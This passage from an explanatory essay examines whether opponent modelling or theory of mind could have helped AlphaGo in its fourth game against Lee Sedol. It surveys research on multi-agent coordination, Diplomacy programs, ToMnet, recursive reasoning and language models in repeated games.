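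A program can also learn to work with people without a human model. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse and colleagues (2021) trained a program with many self-play agents, including early, unskilled versions of each. It worked better with people than a program that had trained with an imitation of human players. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha and colleagues (2025) kept a single training partner and varied the kitchens. Their program also worked better with people than competing methods did. Variety in training can thus replace some knowledge of the partner, perhaps because a program that meets many situations can't rely on one fixed routine.

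### Games with more than two players

The guarantee no longer holds with three or more players, even when they are pure rivals. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Any equal spacing of the players is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many equilibria. If three players each calculate a different one and pick a point from it, they are unlikely to be equally spaced.

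Pluribus won at six-player poker without a theoretical guarantee. Brown and Sandholm aimed to beat strong human players because no theoretical standard seemed right for such games. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) offers one way to include opponent models, by extending the restricted Nash response to several players. The program assumes that each opponent plays as modelled with some probability and otherwise plays a best response.

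Diplomacy, a seven-player board game, depends far more on what the other players expect. Everyone moves at once, and a player usually needs allies to make progress. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin and colleagues (2021) trained a program through self-play alone for the version without negotiation. The program was strong in a two-player variant, but in the full game its play was incompatible with that of programs trained on human games. The team saw this as strong evidence that Diplomacy has several equilibria, and concluded that self-play alone might not be enough to reach superhuman strength.

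Jacob and colleagues, whose method also covered Diplomacy, kept the search close to human play. In its simplest form, the method gives each action a the probability

π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(Q(a) / λ)

where τ(a) is the probability that a human would choose the action, Q(a) is its estimated value, and λ sets how closely the program follows human habits. Say people choose action A 90% of the time and B 10%, and B is worth one point more. With λ = 1, the program chooses B 23% of the time. With λ = 0.2, it chooses B 94% of the time. An action that people never choose keeps a probability of zero, however good it looks.

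The search applies this rule to the other players as well, so it predicts that they will act sensibly and like people. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin and colleagues (2022) added the idea to self-play training. They entered two versions of the resulting program in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Both averaged higher scores than anyone else who played more than two games.

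Cicero, introduced by Meta's researchers in 2022, played the full game of Diplomacy, including negotiation. It used a language model to exchange messages and predicted each player's moves partly from what that player had written. Over 40 games in an anonymous online league, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than once. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wongkamjan and colleagues had people play about two dozen games with Cicero and found that it won mainly through strategy and was still limited at persuasion and deception.

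## Would theory of mind have helped AlphaGo against Lee?

Networks like Maia predict people's moves from moves that people have played before. A program with an explicit theory of mind would instead predict an opponent's moves from estimates of their goals, their beliefs about the position and how deeply they are reasoning.

Some researchers argue that Go programs did not need theory of mind to become strong. In *Towards Properly Implementing Theory of Mind in AI*, van der Meulen, Verbrugge and van Duijn (2025) call it a misconception that every social interaction requires advanced theory of mind. They point out that programs mastered chess and Go through self-play and search, although some people had argued that both games depend heavily on reasoning about the other player's mind. AlphaGo also learned from human games, but the records contained only moves, not what the players were thinking.

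van der Meulen and colleagues also distinguish behaviour from the mechanism behind it. A man may open a door for a colleague because he has worked out what she wants, or because he always opens doors, and an onlooker can't tell which. Only the moves count in a game of Go, so theory of mind would have been worth adding to AlphaGo only if it led to better moves than simpler changes would have.

Lake and colleagues describe a different gap between AlphaGo and human players. People understand Go as a contest with an opponent who has the same goal, under rules about placing stones and scoring. If the rules change so that the first capture wins, or the edges of the board join up, a skilled player can adjust without relearning the game, whereas AlphaGo would have needed reprogramming and retraining. Lake and colleagues also think that people learn Go quickly partly by using intuitive psychology,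 their everyday understanding of other people's goals and beliefs. These arguments concern flexibility and speed of learning, which AlphaGo didn't need to win four games of ordinary Go.

### How a program can learn to model other agents

Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, trained a system called ToMnet to predict the behaviour of other programs, or agents, from observation alone. It has three parts:

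- The **character net** converts records of an agent's past behaviour into a set of numbers that summarise what is distinctive about that agent.
- The **mental state net** does the same for what the agent has done so far in the current episode.
- The **prediction net** combines both summaries with the current situation and gives a probability for each possible next action.

ToMnet trained on many different agents, so it could make reasonable predictions about a new one before seeing it act. A few observations then refined those predictions. In one experiment, agents moved around an 11-by-11 grid containing four objects, and each agent had its own preferences among them. After observing one complete episode, ToMnet could predict which object the same agent would seek on a different grid. AlphaGo would have needed to learn about Lee this quickly in Seoul, because it had only three games against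 him before the fourth.

Rabinowitz and colleagues also adapted the Sally-Anne test, which psychologists use to check whether a child understands false beliefs. The child watches someone leave an object in one place and go away. Another person moves the object, and the child says where the first person will look for it. In the grid version, an agent saw the object it preferred but first had to walk to another location. Sometimes the objects swapped places while the agent was too far away to see. The agent then tended to head back to the old place. ToMnet predicted this even though its own input showed the swap, but it overestimated how much distant changes would affect the agent.

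The agents in this experiment had false beliefs because they couldn't see the whole grid. Nothing on a Go board is hidden, so Lee could be wrong only about what a position was worth or what would follow from it. To recognise such an error, a program has to evaluate the position better than its opponent. When Lee played the wedge at move 78, AlphaGo's evaluation may have been wrong. A program that used this evaluation to work out what Lee had misunderstood could have attributed its own mistake to him.

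ToMnet also only made predictions. Rabinowitz and colleagues left it to later work to build such a network into an agent that has to act on those predictions.

### Reasoning about the opponent's reasoning

Theory of mind can be recursive, as when a player considers what the opponent thinks the player will do. In *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013) measured how much each extra level, or order, of this reasoning helps in simple competitive games.

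Suppose Ann and Bea have both been playing rock in rock-paper-scissors, and Ann is choosing her next hand.

| Order | Ann's reasoning | Bea's predicted hand | Ann's hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Bea will repeat rock | Rock | Paper |
| 1 | Bea expects Ann to repeat rock | Paper | Scissors |
| 2 | Bea expects Ann to play paper against her rock | Scissors | Rock |
| 3 | Bea is reasoning at order 2 herself | Rock | Paper |

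de Weerd and colleagues had simulated players of neighbouring orders play 500 series of 20 games. First-order players mostly beat zero-order players, and second-order players beat first-order players by slightly less. Third-order players had only a small advantage over second-order ones, and fourth-order players had none over third-order ones. One reason is that rock-paper-scissors allows only three different predictions, so the third order in the table leads Ann back to the same hand as order zero. But third-order players also gained little in a version with five hands, so the number of hands can't be the whole explanation.

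Players in these games choose at the same time, whereas Go players take turns and see every move. *What Drives People's Choices in Turn-Taking Games, if not Game-Theoretic Rationality?* (2017) notes that some turn-taking games require second-order theory of mind from people who don't know backward induction, which means working back from the end of a game. Minimax is a form of backward induction, and AlphaGo's search approximates it. AlphaGo could therefore search many moves ahead, through each side's replies to the other, without representing anyone's thoughts.

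### Better play without a better picture of the opponent

A person who discovers that an opponent always plays rock can predict the opponent's next move and also switch to paper. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses this example to describe how prediction and adaptation go together in people. A program, however, can improve at one without improving at the other.

Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, tested language models on a repeated game of hide-and-seek with two hiding places. In each of 50 rounds, both players choose a place at the same time. The seeker gains a point if the choices match and loses one if they differ, and the hider's score is the reverse. The opponents were algorithms, some of which reasoned recursively about the other player, so the researchers knew what each opponent predicted the model would do. They could compare this with the model's account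 of its opponent's prediction.

Before training on examples of good choices, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, lost an average of about 14 points per match in each role against a second-order opponent. After training, it gained an average of 2.3 points as seeker and lost 1.2 as hider. A second version, trained to state the opponent's strategy and likely move before choosing, also played better in both roles. Xie and colleagues asked this second version what its opponent believed, and in a separate test they asked GPT-5.4, a much stronger OpenAI model, the same question. They compared the answers with a constant guess of 50%.

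| Model | Mean squared error of its belief reports | Error of always guessing 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B after training | 0.016 | 0.011 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.027 | 0.013 |

Both models did worse than the constant guess, which is compatible with better play because the game has only two choices. A seeker should look in the first hiding place whether they give it a 51% or a 99% chance, so a model can choose well with a poor estimate.

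GPT-5.4 picked the better action in 66.7% of 54 decisions when it relied on its own estimates of its opponent's beliefs, and in 96.3% when Xie and colleagues supplied the true beliefs. The sample is small, and a simple rule could have turned the supplied belief into the right choice. But the gap suggests that, for GPT-5.4, working out an opponent's beliefs from past moves was harder than acting on them. AlphaGo would also have had to work out Lee's beliefs, which he never revealed during play, in a game with hundreds of possible moves.

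### What an opponent model does to a tree search

Programmers have long tried to include knowledge of the opponent in game-tree search. *CogniPlay* (2025) describes an early version of minimax that used statistics about the opponent's search algorithm, and a later one that inferred which mixture of ready-made models best fitted the opponent. These methods depended on extensive knowledge of the particular game.

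*Know your Enemy* (Weil, Meuser and colleagues, 2023) tested opponent models in a search much like AlphaGo's. The test game was Pommerman, a video game in which four players try to blow each other up with bombs. The first method explored only the program's own moves, while a fixed model chose everyone else's. The second also explored the nearest opponent's moves, using priors from the program's own policy network.

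They first tested both methods against the opponents the fixed model represented, then against similar opponents that behaved somewhat differently. If all four programs playing were equally strong, each would win 25% of games, not counting draws.

| Search method | Win rate against the modelled opponents | Win rate against the different opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed model for all opponents | 78% | 78% |
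| Nearest opponent's moves explored too | 91% | 66% |

The second method was better in the first test but worse in the second. Weil and colleagues suggest that it overestimated the new opponents and so played too defensively, which led to many draws. When they gave it an untrained network, it predicted that its nearest opponent would play badly and chose risky moves that failed against the real one. They concluded that there may be no single model that works well against every opponent.

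A search that always takes the opponent's moves from a fixed model may never find the best play if the model is wrong, and searching deeper can even make its choices worse. A safer design for AlphaGo would have used a model of Lee only to set the priors for his moves. The search could still have shifted towards a better reply to which the model gave a low probability.

Opponent models also take time to run. In the first method, replacing simple hand-written rules with a neural network raised the average search time from 35 to 267 milliseconds per move, well over the game's limit of 100. Weil and colleagues attribute the slowdown to their prototype, which ran this network on one position at a time. AlphaGo had about a minute per move in Seoul, but extra network evaluations would still have reduced the number of simulations it could run.

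### Before move 78: expecting the wedge

A model of Lee could have helped first by raising the prior AlphaGo gave the wedge before he played it. In the earlier illustration, a prior of 1 in 10,000 gave a move about ten visits out of 100,000, and the search needed about 40 before it began comparing replies, so a prior of 1 in 2,500 would have been enough.

Lee's recorded games might have helped AlphaGo estimate how likely he was to play a surprising move, but they would not have pointed to the wedge in particular. Suppose that in 2% of positions he plays a move the network considers very unlikely, twice the rate of other professionals, and that a typical position has 150 such moves. A model of Lee that spread the 2% evenly over those moves would give each a prior of about 1 in 7,500, or 13 visits out of 100,000, compared with seven for an average professional.

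Theory of mind could have narrowed the choice of moves to examine. Lee needed to achieve something in the centre, so complicated moves there deserved extra attention. But Redmond could reason this way and still didn't expect the wedge. Lee said the wedge was a last resort, so there may have been no plan to detect much earlier.

Widening the search also leaves fewer simulations for Lee's ordinary replies. If a fifth of the simulations at each of his turns went to unusual moves suggested by the model, only 0.8⁴, or 41%, would still be following his ordinary replies after four of his turns. AlphaGo could have explored more widely without a model of Lee by adding random noise to the priors, as AlphaGo Zero did in training. This would have used up simulations too, but it would have worked against any opponent.

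The benefit would probably have been small, because the wedge seems to fail against the right reply. Earlier search would have helped only if it had led AlphaGo to L10, the reply analysts recommend. With the same value network, AlphaGo might have searched the position for longer and still chosen K10.

### At move 79: asking why Lee had played there

A strange move from a strong player is a reason to stop and think, because the player may have seen something. Suppose AlphaGo's evaluation is badly wrong in 5% of positions like this one. A player of Lee's strength makes a move this strange in 20% of the positions where it is wrong, but in only 2% of the others. After such a move, the probability that the evaluation is wrong is

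(0.05 × 0.20) / (0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.02) = 34%

A beginner might make strange moves equally often in both kinds of position, and then the probability would stay at 5%. Whether a strange move is a serious warning therefore depends on who plays it.

AlphaGo would have had time to act on the warning. At about a minute per move, it would have used roughly 40 minutes of its two hours by then. Ten minutes on move 79 would have allowed about ten times as many simulations as usual. Van der Meulen and colleagues recommend a similar division of effort for AI systems that work with people, with the system relying on routines by default and reasoning explicitly about other minds only when the situation calls for it, as people tend to do.

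But AlphaGo could have detected an unusual move without theory of mind. DeepMind could have programmed it to search longer after any move with a prior below, say, 1 in 1,000. An estimate of the opponent's strength would improve this rule for a program that plays both beginners and professionals, but AlphaGo's only opponent in Seoul was a 9-dan professional, so the simple rule would have worked just as well.

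Either approach would have given Lee a new way to bluff. He could have played odd but harmless moves to make AlphaGo waste time, and eight ten-minute searches would have used up its remaining 80 minutes. DeepMind could have limited this by capping the extra time. Odd moves also tend to weaken the position of the player who makes them.

A longer search might not have found a better reply. In the experiments on KataGo, extra search usually found a winning move against an early attacker, but even a billion visits weren't enough against a later one. If AlphaGo's value network misjudged the positions after K10, better training would have been a more reliable fix than more search time.

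Theory of mind could even have made AlphaGo less careful. Its value network gave it a win rate of about 70% after the wedge. If it had trusted that figure, it could have dismissed the strange move as a mistake or an act of desperation and replied quickly. Desperation would have been close to Lee's own account. To treat the wedge as a warning, AlphaGo had to allow that Lee might understand the position better than it did.

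### After move 87: setting better traps

After its win rate fell, AlphaGo made several threats that any professional would answer correctly. A model of human error could have helped it choose moves that were harder to answer. Lee played in his last overtime period for nearly two hours and had to make many difficult decisions quickly, but AlphaGo did not take his remaining time into account.

Suppose AlphaGo could have set five separate traps, any one of which would have won the game if Lee had missed the right reply.

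| Chance that Lee misses each reply | Chance that he misses at least one of five |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.5% |
| 3% | 14% |
| 10% | 41% |

The obvious threats AlphaGo made probably belong in the first row or below it. Finding traps for the other rows would have required data on how often top professionals miss particular kinds of reply in overtime. Such mistakes are rare, so the estimates would have been rough. If the model predicted a 10% chance of a miss and the true figure was 3%, AlphaGo would have overestimated the trap's chance of working about threefold.

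A wrong estimate of the opponent does little harm when a program is already losing, but relying on the same model is riskier in an even game. Weil and colleagues further trained some of their Pommerman programs against weak opponents. The programs became passive, mostly waiting for their opponents to make mistakes. One version's win rate rose from about 80% to 90%, but Weil and colleagues expect this strategy to fail against better players.

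Estimating Lee's beliefs could also have helped AlphaGo catch up gradually. Lee was playing safely, presumably because he believed he was ahead. A program that detected this could have looked for moves where Lee's safest reply would lose him a point or two. AlphaGo's training discouraged this approach because it counted only wins and losses.

A longer search, and training on the score as well as the result, could have solved part of the problem without any model of Lee. But perfect knowledge of Go alone would not have let AlphaGo predict which of several losing moves a person was most likely to answer wrongly. That required a model of human error, though a table of error rates might have been enough, without any model of what Lee was thinking.

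### Between games: noticing Lee's change of plan

Irpan (2016) wrote on his blog that Lee reportedly stayed up all night after the second game with several other professionals to work out strategies for the third. According to Irpan, these players understood well how AlphaGo worked and used that knowledge to develop their ideas. Van der Meulen and colleagues call this kind of knowledge a "theory of AI mind" and recommend that people who work with an AI system acquire it.

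AlphaGo could have kept a similar record of Lee. de Weerd and colleagues gave their simulated players a simple way to learn which order of reasoning predicted an opponent best, and a program could use the same rule for a guess about Lee's strategy. Let c be its confidence in the guess, between 0 and 1, and λ the speed at which it learns. After each game,

c becomes (1 − λ) · c + λ if the guess was right

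c becomes (1 − λ) · c if the guess was wrong

Suppose the program guessed that Lee would play amashi, taking territory first and invading later, with c = 0 after the first game and λ = 0.3. If Redmond was right that Lee had been trying amashi since the second game, c would have risen to 0.3 after that game and 0.51 after the third. But Lee also attacked from the start in the third game. If the program had counted this as a different strategy, c would have dropped to 0.21. Two games were too few to settle whether the guess was right, and the result depended on how the program classified them.

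Even a correct guess would have helped AlphaGo only if it led to better moves. AlphaGo could have avoided building a large framework in the centre, or spent a move reinforcing it before Lee invaded. Either choice would have left it somewhat worse off if Lee had chosen another plan, and he had little to lose by changing, since he had already lost the match. AlphaGo also won the fifth game without adapting, although Lee's opening again looked like amashi.

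Inferring what Lee believed about AlphaGo might have been more valuable. If Lee kept looking for complicated fights, he may have believed that AlphaGo handled them badly. DeepMind could then have checked whether he was right. AlphaGo had won all three games up to that point, so its results would have given little reason for concern.

Training an attacker against AlphaGo before the match would have tested for such a weakness, and any repair would have helped against every opponent. But the attacker might not have found the weakness that mattered in the fourth game. KataGo still had exploitable weaknesses after nine rounds of attack and repair.
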